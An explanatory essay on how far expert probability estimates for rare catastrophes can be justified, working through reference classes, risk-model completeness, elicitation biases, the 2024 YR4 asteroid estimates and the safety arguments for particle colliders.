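# When expert probability estimates for rare risks are justified

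## What a probability for a rare event claims and what can support it

Experts on dangerous technologies and natural hazards often have to give a probability for an event that has seldom or never happened. Nuclear regulators ask for the yearly chance of a reactor meltdown. Officials responsible for a town below a volcano ask how likely an eruption is to reach it. Politicians and journalists now ask AI researchers for the chance that their field will cause human extinction. A common way to get such figures is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people with relevant knowledge.

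An expert's estimate of "1 in 10,000 per year" may rest on decades of operating records, a physical calculation or little more than an impression, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. Whether the estimate is justified depends on what it means and what evidence supports it.

### Two readings of one number

The statement that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident can be read in two ways. On the frequency reading, it means that about one in 10,000 plant-years contains such an accident, over a very large number of plant-years. A fleet of 400 identical plants would then have one roughly every 25 years. On the degree-of-belief reading, also called Bayesian or subjective, the number measures how strongly someone expects the accident this year, given their evidence. This reading can apply to an event that will have only one chance to occur. *An Analysis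 and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates for hazards that might end civilisation or humanity, and reports that the Bayesian reading dominates that field, while frequencies are more common in public health.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed to settle the dispute between the two schools by giving each idea its own word. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of confidence, which they measured by comparison with a lottery basket. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, everyone has the same degree of confidence that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and that degree is what "probability 0.632" means. Likewise, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is the confidence one would have that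 a blind draw from a basket of 10,000 will produce one specified coupon.

The basket defines what the speaker means but doesn't show that the speaker should be that confident. Kaplan and Garrick held, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same probability, but thin evidence may not single out any number. In a well-known example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and nothing more is known. Someone who treats all side lengths as equally likely will give a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under half a foot. Treating all face areas as equally likely gives 1/4, and treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8. All three answers come from the same rule, which is to spread belief evenly where there is no reason to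 favour one possibility. Jaynes proposed a further condition that sometimes picks out one answer. Critics of the rule reply that in complete ignorance it is better to give a range, or no probability at all.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a balanced die to illustrate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation. Each face has a known probability of 1/6, and only the outcome of the throw is uncertain. If the die may be loaded and nobody knows how, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A person who has never seen the suspect die thrown might still give a six a probability of 1/6, but a hundred throws could change that estimate a great deal, whereas they would not change the estimate for the balanced die. On a strict frequency reading, 1/6 is wrong for the loaded die, a point that Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's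 *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* makes with a loaded coin.

Rare risks usually involve both kinds of uncertainty, and a single number does not separate them. Kaplan and Garrick proposed stating a probability for each possible frequency instead. Suppose an analyst sees a 90% chance that a plant's accident frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The probability of an accident next year is the average of the two frequencies, weighted by those chances: 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.00011. That is about 1 in 9,000, which is neither of the frequencies the analyst considers possible. More than nine tenths of it comes from the higher frequency, which the analyst considers unlikely.

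Experience corrects such an estimate very slowly. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and a year passes without one. That outcome had a probability of 0.9999 under the lower estimate and 0.999 under the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of 1.0009. A century without an accident favours it by a factor of about 1.09, and reaching a factor of 20 would take about 3,300 years. An accident in the first year would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher estimate by a factor of 10, but it would not refute the lower one, because events with a chance of 1 in 10,000 sometimes happen.

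The usual ways of grading forecasters have the same problem. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The common Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. After a year without the event, the two experts' scores differ by less than a millionth, although their estimates differ tenfold. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Checking calibration for probabilities near 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of forecasts.

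To show with 95% confidence that a yearly accident rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 years without an accident. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of research on expert judgment of accident risks, cite a finding that the failure rates that standards require of safety-critical systems are too low ever to be demonstrated, even at the least strict level. They argue that an expert who signs off on such a rate is in practice endorsing the design and the process that produced it, even though the endorsement is stated as a probability.

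### Four kinds of support

Since the outcome will seldom show whether an estimate was justified, the justification has to come from elsewhere. The most familiar source is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequency to inform its probability. Life insurers, for example, use death rates among similar people. But it is hard to decide which cases are similar enough. A man of sixty may also be a smoker, a cyclist and the son of parents who lived to ninety, and each of these classes has its own death rate. The philosopher Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that the right class seems to depend on all the evidence relevant to the man's lifespan, and that it is unclear how to tell what is relevant without already using probabilities. Choosing a class therefore takes judgment even when data are plentiful. Measurements require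 judgment too. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a European Food Safety Authority document, notes that even ideal data are rarely representative, and that someone has to decide whether they apply from one country to another or from the past to the future.

The reference class for a rare event is small or empty. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not occurred in N trials has a probability of 1/(N + 2) of occurring on the next. If each year counts as a trial, 50 years without an accident give a probability of about 2%, and it takes 9,998 such years to reach 1 in 10,000. Analysts who want smaller probabilities from short records have to add assumptions. Beard and colleagues describe estimates for catastrophic biological attacks that extrapolate from the record of smaller attacks by assuming that deaths follow a particular mathematical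 curve, even at sizes nobody has observed. They also note that an event that would have wiped out humanity cannot appear in the history of any surviving observer, however likely it once was.

A tested theory can support a probability when past cases are missing. Engineers can estimate how likely a bridge is to collapse without records of similar bridges collapsing, because the mechanics of loaded beams has been tested successfully elsewhere. Rae and Alexander list short-term weather forecasting, fire and explosion modelling and the analysis of loaded structures among the methods that yield accurate numbers. All of these use known principles to calculate a system's future state from its present state. Rae and Alexander think this approach has the greatest advantage where a few physical laws from a single field govern the outcome, and the least where it is unclear what belongs in the model.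 It is better suited to predicting how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the planet than to predicting what governments will do about it.

Many systems are too complicated for one theory, but an analyst can break them into parts. A risk model sets out the ways harm can happen and assigns a probability to each step. Its inputs are the starting events, conditions and capabilities from which it calculates harm. The calculation uses the rule that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Dependence between A and B can greatly change the result. If each of two backup pumps fails on 1 occasion in 100, and they fail independently, both will fail on 1 occasion in 10,000. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first has failed, perhaps because the same flood reaches both, both will fail on 1 occasion in 1,000.

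Risk models are valuable because they can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from steps that have. Operating records, laboratory tests and experience with similar parts elsewhere can each provide evidence for a step. Without such evidence, breaking the event into steps does little to guarantee a good estimate. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of researchers used the same simple chain, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments on influenza viruses. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

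A risk model also needs to include the right inputs. Inputs are enumerable if people can define and list them in advance, so that little of the risk lies outside the list. The valves, pumps and power supplies of a finished plant come close to that. Inputs are open-ended if nobody can list them all in advance because new kinds keep appearing, as with the capabilities of AI systems. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often fall back on best guesses about these capabilities because they lack empirical evidence.

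When none of this support is available, a person's record of well-calibrated probabilities on similar questions is still a reason to trust their next estimate, even if they cannot fully explain it. Superforecasters, for example, are people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. But this support depends on how similar the questions are. A good record on elections and ceasefires over the coming year, where both outcomes are common, may be little evidence that someone can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk. Weighting experts by their answers to test questions from their own field also relies on the assumption that performance on questions with known answers carries over to questions with unknown ones.

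In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor count only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: inductive, deductive and subjective. Their inductive way corresponds to the reference class. Theories and risk models both work by deduction, but they are worth separating because they tend to go wrong in different places. A theory may not hold under the conditions in question, while a risk model may leave something out. A forecaster's record is also worth separating from bare subjective estimation, because it is evidence that a sceptic can inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in every case the forecaster and the sceptic must already share some assumptions about the world that neither can prove.

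### Risk outside the list

Completeness is the degree to which a risk model's list covers the ways harm can actually occur. The law of total probability shows how much it matters. If s stands for each scenario on the list, and the scenarios do not overlap, then

P(harm) = sum of P(s) × P(harm given s) over all listed scenarios + P(unlisted) × P(harm given unlisted).

A published estimate often gives only the sum. In an invented example, analysts have listed three events that could start an accident at a plant. They think there is a 5% chance that they have missed another route to an accident, and that this route, if it exists, would cause one about once in 1,000 years.

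| Route | Probability of the route | Probability of harm by that route | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe break | 0.001 a year | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Power failure | 0.01 a year | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Flood | 0.0005 a year | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| Missed route | 0.05 that it exists | 0.001 a year | 0.00005 |

The listed scenarios add up to 0.00002 a year, or 1 in 50,000. The missed route adds 0.00005, two and a half times the total for the whole list, which brings the sum to 0.00007, or about 1 in 14,000.

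Suppose the analysts hire better experts, who study the pipes, the power supply and the flood defences and find that the listed risk is only half as large. The total falls from 0.00007 to 0.00006. Even if they showed that the listed risk was zero, the total would still be 0.00005, because studying the listed items does not change the last term. To reduce that term to a tenth of the original listed risk, the analysts would need to be 99.8% sure that they had missed no route of this kind.

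The 5% is the difficult figure because nobody can count the scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of an early reactor study objected that any finite list of scenarios must be incomplete, and that they would therefore never trust the results. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what evidence bears on it. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. If it had, it would already have its own entry. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this should change the probability assigned to "other".

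In the invented plant, a century without an accident lowers the probability that the missed route exists only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%. A thousand plant-years, which a large industry can accumulate, lower it to about 1.9%. The calculation also assumes that the route was open during all those years. If the hazard depends on a component installed last spring, the earlier years provide no evidence about it. Uneventful experience is therefore reasonable evidence of completeness when many copies of a system are running and the system stays much the same, but weak evidence when the system keeps changing.

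Kaplan and Garrick's second reply was that incompleteness is no argument against building reactors, since the analysis of any alternative is also incomplete. This is a valid answer to a critic who demands a perfect list of scenarios. But the risk from unlisted scenarios may differ between alternatives. It is usually smaller for an old technology with a long record than for a new one, so a comparison that omits this risk on both sides will unduly favor the new technology.

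Incompleteness remained a problem after the early studies. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a keynote address given 37 years after his paper with Kaplan, Garrick (2018) called it the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He thought the problem could largely be fixed, because analysts know how to assess plants more fully but don't do so because regulations don't require it. That is plausible for omissions somebody has already noticed, but fuller assessments help less with omissions nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed that the same algebra applies to a mistake in the argument behind an estimate.

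### What expertise can add

When a probability estimate has weak support, people may be tempted to trust it because of the standing of whoever gave it. Rae and Alexander point out that "expert" can mean either a person whose judgment others give extra weight because of qualifications and experience, or a person who makes especially accurate forecasts. Safety assessments that treat risk as real and measurable rely on these being the same people.

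Experts' advantage could come from three sources. They may have private information, such as data that outsiders have never seen. They may have causal knowledge. A civil engineer, for example, knows the strength of steel and concrete and how to work out whether a structure made of them will stand. Or they may have general forecasting skill, an ability to extrapolate from past to future that does not depend on the subject.

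Private information helps least with rare accidents, because there are few past cases to know about. Rae and Alexander describe an experiment in which insurance underwriters judged risks of death in the population only slightly better than lay people, even though they saw such figures in their daily work. The review found that when nobody knows the answer until after the forecast, even this advantage disappears, and experts may become overconfident because they believe their information is useful. In some studies, experts gave narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

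General forecasting skill is hard to develop or identify for rare events because estimators get so little feedback. People become expert by practicing tasks that give them clear, repeated feedback. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but an engineer who puts a failure at 1 in 100,000 per year will probably retire without learning how good that estimate was, even after thirty years of making such estimates. Nobody can pick out gifted estimators in advance either, since the only known way to find them is by their past performance. The questions in the tournament that identified the superforecasters were mainly about newsworthy events, especially political ones, so Rae and Alexander could not rule out that the winners simply knew more about current affairs.

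Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". In terms of the completeness equation, an engineer may know a good deal about the probability of harm given a broken pipe, but has no comparable mechanism for judging the probability that the list lacks an entry.

Their severe verdict rests on thinner evidence than its tone suggests. An earlier review that they rely on found that none of eight studies comparing experts with lay people had measured the accuracy of the risk estimates. The studies showed only that the groups differed, and several had failed to match the groups for age, sex and education. This research leaves the superiority of experts unproven, but does not disprove it. On causal knowledge, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong dissented in the other direction, arguing that a little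 knowledge of a field improves forecasts and that more knowledge adds nothing.

Asking several experts usually helps, because the errors partly cancel if some guess too high and others too low. Rae and Alexander find that a simple average does about as well as the elaborate methods in the safety literature. But when everyone errs in the same direction, as when a whole profession has overlooked a scenario, the average is no better than an opinion picked at random. The evidence on splitting a question into smaller ones is also mixed. Splitting makes the reasoning visible and lets specialists answer what they know, but if the question is divided wrongly, even careful answers to the parts won't answer the original question.

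### When to ask experts, and how their answers go wrong

Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, is more hopeful about the method, within limits. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he warned against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It should build on the best available research and analysis, and be used only when these still leave people knowing too little to make a decision in time. A good protocol is not cheap either, because it takes repeated testing and revision.

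Someone must also be able to predict the thing in question. Morgan stressed this condition in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk from shortly before the paper appeared. People can know a great deal about a subject without having any basis for predicting it, and he thought we should be more doubtful that they have one as questions move from empirical science and well-validated models towards matters that depend on how individuals and societies behave. Rae and Alexander hold a similar view, but they differ from Morgan on how to handle several experts' answers. Morgan generally prefers to show the range of opinion, because an average of experts who hold different theories may represent nobody's judgment.

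When members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on verbal labels for cancer risk, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude. Some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". Numbers at least let people discover such disagreements, which is a good reason to ask for them even when little evidence supports them, but not a reason to treat them as measurements.

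Several biases distort experts' answers. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It affects both the probabilities and the list of scenarios, since people tend to leave out what does not occur to them. Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little. Framing also affects the answers. Experts given a detailed description of operator error and a short one of mechanical failure tend to give answers dominated by operator error, when they should treat the missing detail as extra uncertainty. Rae and Alexander add that experts may shape a problem around the figures they already have and leave out factors that are hard to quantify.

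The best-documented fault is overconfidence. Morgan summarised 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time. The ranges were typically too narrow. For more than two decades, even physicists' uncertainty ranges around the recommended value for the speed of light did not contain the value accepted today. Overconfidence is especially serious when estimating a rare risk, because the question is about the far end of the range.

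To keep experts from anchoring on their best estimate, interviewers ask for the extremes first. They also press for cases that the expert has forgotten. It is less certain how well these techniques work than the manuals imply. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* compared the available methods, tested some of them, and found a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every methodological choice.

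Morgan illustrates the questioning with a colleague's drive to the airport. Morgan tells the colleague to assume normal traffic, with no major accidents, ice storms, presidential motorcades or terrorist attacks, and asks for the longest time the drive could take. The colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight, and on reflection says it might take 65. An elicitation needs some conditions like these, and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* makes a well-defined question a required step in every method. The exclusions matter little for an ordinary trip, but in a study of rare disasters the excluded conditions may account for most of the risk.

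## Asteroid impacts and collider safety: estimates from physics

Asteroid impacts are one of the few possible global catastrophes whose probability scientists can calculate with very little expert elicitation. Small asteroids hit Earth often enough for scientists to count the impacts, telescopes can find many of the larger ones long before they arrive, and the theory that predicts their paths has passed centuries of tests. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make an exception for asteroids.

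### How often asteroids hit Earth

US government satellites have recorded more than 1,000 fireballs, the flashes that small asteroids make as they break up in the atmosphere. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026) describes NASA's public database of these events as the largest record of impactors a metre or more across, with coverage of about 80% of Earth's surface. Larger bodies hit less often, and the decline follows a fairly regular curve. One formula fitted to fireballs, listed in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), is approximately

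impacts per year by bodies wider than D metres = 37 × D^(−2.7).

Bodies wider than 1 metre therefore hit about 37 times a year. For bodies wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region, the formula gives about 1 in 17,000 per year. Nobody has recorded an impact of that size, so this figure is reliable only if the curve continues beyond the data. The curve eventually fails for larger bodies. For those wider than 1.5 kilometres, the formula gives about 1 in 10 million per year, while published estimates are around one in several hundred thousand.

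Estimates for large bodies therefore rely mainly on telescopes. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) generated 5 million simulated asteroids whose orbits matched a model of the real population, and used a NASA service to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit Earth in those 750 million asteroid-years, a rate of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. The team then estimated how many real asteroids are wider than 140 metres. Astronomers had found 10,502 by mid-2023, and three studies estimated the share already found at 38%, 47% and 55%. Using an average of 46%, the team inferred a total of 22,800. Multiplying this total by the rate per asteroid gives 0.00009 impacts a year, or about 1 in 11,000.

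The estimate rests on only three hits. When the team tried two and four instead, the yearly frequency came out at 0.00006 and 0.00012. A standard 95% interval for a count of three is wider, from 0.00002 to 0.00027 a year. But the result agrees fairly well with earlier work. Nugent and colleagues list eight estimates going back to 1941, and five of them lie between 0.00004 and 0.0001, although the highest is 50 times the lowest. They infer from this stability that the undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits like those of the known ones, except perhaps for objects from outside the solar system, which surveys may systematically miss.

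Impact rates estimated from fireball records and telescope surveys can be compared only for small objects, and they differ by about a factor of ten. Surveys imply that a body about 10 metres wide hits Earth once every 20 to 40 years, while fireball records imply once every 2 to 3 years. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, identified 14 such impacts in 30 years of satellite data. They tested whether a planet's gravity had pulled apart a larger asteroid, leaving fragments that were especially likely to hit Earth. They found no evidence of such a breakup in roughly the last 10,000 years, and only weak evidence of an older one. The gap remains unexplained. It may not extend to large asteroids, which telescopes see much more easily, but it is a reason not to treat "1 in 11,000" as precise.

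### The rise and fall of the 2024 YR4 estimate

Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can calculate the probability that it will hit Earth instead of relying on a population average. The ATLAS telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. Monitoring centres soon identified a possible collision on 22 December 2032. The probability passed 1% on 27 January 2025. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the probability reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and within days to 0.004%.

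The asteroid's path did not change during these weeks. Observations of an asteroid are compatible with a range of orbits, and by 2032 those orbits would have spread into a long, thin strip of possible positions. The impact probability is roughly the share of the strip that Earth covers. If the strip is a million kilometres long and all positions along it are equally likely, the probability is about 1.3%, because Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If better measurements shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside it, the probability rises to 3.2%. If the next measurements shorten it to 200,000 kilometres and Earth is now outside it, the probability falls to zero. Detlef Koschny, a planetary scientist at the Technical University of Munich, told Scientific American that the probability goes up as the uncertainty shrinks, "until the uncertainty area doesn't cross our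 planet at all".

If a probability of 3% is justified, perfect information would raise it to 100% in 3 cases out of 100 and lower it to zero in the other 97, so the average would still be 3%. The rise in January was therefore no reason to expect a further rise. In early February, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) presented NASA's simulations of how the estimate might change with more observations. It would probably fall below 0.1%, but in the worst simulated case it rose above 20%. The collapse that followed was therefore the most likely outcome under the calculation.

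A single miss cannot show whether 3% was well calibrated, but the long-run frequency of impacts offers a rough check. Asteroids of this size hit about once in 5,000 years. If every impactor is first given a 1% probability, and such estimates are well calibrated, then about 100 asteroids will reach 1% for each one that hits. That is one every 50 years, which matches how often Farnocchia said such an alert should occur. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) proposes a reference class instead. It compares how often asteroids hit with how often monitoring systems list a new threat, and uses the result as the initial probability for any newly listed object. This is a sensible starting point when almost nothing is known about the orbit, but a poor reason to dismiss a later estimate of 3%, because most listed objects never get near that figure.

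### What went into the orbit calculation

Most of the uncertainty came from a few early measurements. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) explain that these measurements constrained the orbit most because the asteroid was then closest to Earth. Astronomers remeasured the early images, and the ATLAS team found one from 25 December in which the asteroid was a faint streak. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week in February. When observations resumed, the asteroid was so faint that only very large telescopes could measure it well, and data from those telescopes ruled out the impact.

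Analysts had to judge how much weight to give each of these measurements, which to reject as outliers and how to allow for timing errors. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian centre NEODyS calculated the orbit separately and compared results in January. They agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three estimates should cross 1% at the same time, since that threshold would trigger an international warning. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a peak of 2.8%. Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) report in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* that on 8 March the centres formally excluded an Earth impact in 2032.

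The Moon was still inside the strip, and NASA's probability of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% in February 2025 to 4.3%. The asteroid became too faint for telescopes on the ground until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to reproduce the calculation approximately. It describes the asteroid's position in 2032 by its distance along a line. To hit the Moon, the asteroid would have to be between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres. The old orbit put it at −269,000 kilometres, with a standard error of 23,000. A normal curve with that mean and standard error has 4.2% of its area between the two limits, very close to NASA's figure. The new orbit puts the asteroid at −280,610 kilometres, with a standard error of 720, so the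 nearest impact position is now 28 standard errors away.

The same observations tested the earlier orbit, and the telescope found the asteroid only half a standard error from its predicted place in the sky. de Wit and colleagues also checked a small force that could have affected the prediction, the recoil from the heat the asteroid radiates, and found that it added only 5% to the uncertainty. Physicists can list nearly all the inputs to an orbit calculation: measured positions, the gravity of known bodies and a few weak forces whose size they can estimate.

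According to NASA (2026), the change reflected greater precision, not a shift in the asteroid's path. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre in 2032, and an impact on Earth or the Moon is no longer possible for at least 100 years. It is about 61 metres wide, according to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026).

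### How large is catastrophic?

Physics is less helpful for estimating how much harm an impact would do. In a talk on impact risk, NASA (2025) described large uncertainties in every part of the damage estimate, from the asteroid's properties to the place it strikes. Estimates of global effects are especially hard to test. A very large impact could darken the sky with dust and cool the climate, but nobody has observed one on Earth, so researchers use volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts as substitutes.

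To estimate the probability of a global catastrophe from an asteroid impact, an analyst has to decide how large an asteroid must be to cause one. Earlier work put the threshold at about 1.5 kilometres. A dissenting appendix to a 2010 National Academies report gave 3 kilometres as the best estimate, with the objection that a published average of 91 deaths a year assumed a significantly lower threshold. Impacts above the threshold accounted for about half of those deaths. If the number of impacts falls as a power of asteroid size, with an exponent between 2 and 2.7, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3 kilometres divides the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 4 to 6.5, without any change in what astronomers know about asteroids.

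How human societies would respond is even more uncertain. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, surveyed the literature and found that most studies concentrate on physical and environmental effects. Some possible consequences were missing entirely, such as an asteroid explosion that inadvertently starts a nuclear war. An analyst can therefore have a good estimate of how often 3-kilometre asteroids hit Earth but a much weaker estimate of how often asteroids will kill a quarter of humanity.

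### Why physicists thought the collider was safe

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, collides protons at very high energies. Before it opened, critics worried about three ways such experiments might destroy the Earth. A collision might push space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. It might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might produce a small black hole that would swallow the planet.

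Physicists had no past disasters to count, so they looked for natural experiments. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with far more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, the Moon and many visible stars should already be gone. According to Ord and colleagues, Hut and Rees first used this argument in 1983, against the first of the three fears.

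The argument is weaker against strangelets. A cosmic ray usually hits something nearly at rest, so anything it creates moves away quickly and has little chance to interact, but two beams colliding head-on can leave their products moving slowly. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz addressed this in a 1999 analysis for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States, by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how common such strangelets can be. From this limit, they put the risk from RHIC at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

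Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that this reasoning ignored survivorship bias. They corrected for it with a model of when planets form, and found that the risk was less than 1 in a trillion per year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years with the earlier argument as its safety justification.

In 2008, Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes at the LHC posed no significant risk. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes too, and ordinary matter would have stopped them inside the Earth, which has survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow so quickly that they would already have destroyed white dwarfs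 and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one of less than 10^(−40) in a talk.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues accepted that these arguments were thorough, but denied that a figure like this could be the probability of disaster. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument, then

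P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed).

This has the same form as the completeness equation, with a flawed argument in place of an unlisted scenario.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument. If the report had calculated 10^(−40) instead, the total would still be about one in a million.

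The correction matters only for very small probabilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake would hardly have affected the 3.1% estimate for 2024 YR4. The correction also usually raises the estimate, because when the calculated figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher.

To estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Studies of hospitals implied dose errors in 1% to 2% of drug administrations. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. The chance of error also grows with the number of steps in an argument. The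 1999 strangelet analysis had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and it is unclear how well it applies to a safety report that many physicists have examined. Many of the statistical mistakes were rounding or transcription errors, which need not affect a paper's conclusion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Their examples from physics are more relevant here. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it. These cases show that competent physicists can make serious mistakes, but two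 famous failures are not enough to estimate how often they do.

Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments can make the second term much smaller, although it will never disappear because no argument can be certain. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the second term then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. As with backup pumps, a shared weakness reduces the benefit: if the second argument fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, the term falls only to one in 10 million. The variety of the black-hole arguments strengthens them, since a mistake about evaporation would not change the fact that old white dwarfs exist. Independent calculations similarly reduce the risk from arithmetic errors. Three groups separately measured the position of 2024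 YR4 in the 2026 telescope images, and their results agreed.

### The number the equation cannot supply

The equation follows from the rules of probability, but it doesn't provide the probabilities that go into it. Error rates offer some evidence about P(A flawed), but there is no comparable evidence about the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument. The example assumes this chance is 1 in 1,000, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

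| Assumed probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Knowing that a safety argument is flawed does not establish how likely the catastrophe is. The flaw could be anything from a misprint that leaves the estimated risk unchanged to a missing physical process that changes it completely. Correcting a flaw can even lower the bound on the risk, as it did when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument. A better model does not solve the problem, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model cannot be used to estimate what the risk would be if that model were wrong. The analyst still has to judge how plausible the catastrophe was before anyone made the argument, and the calculation was supposed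 to replace that kind of judgment.

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LHC. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of a flawed safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument.

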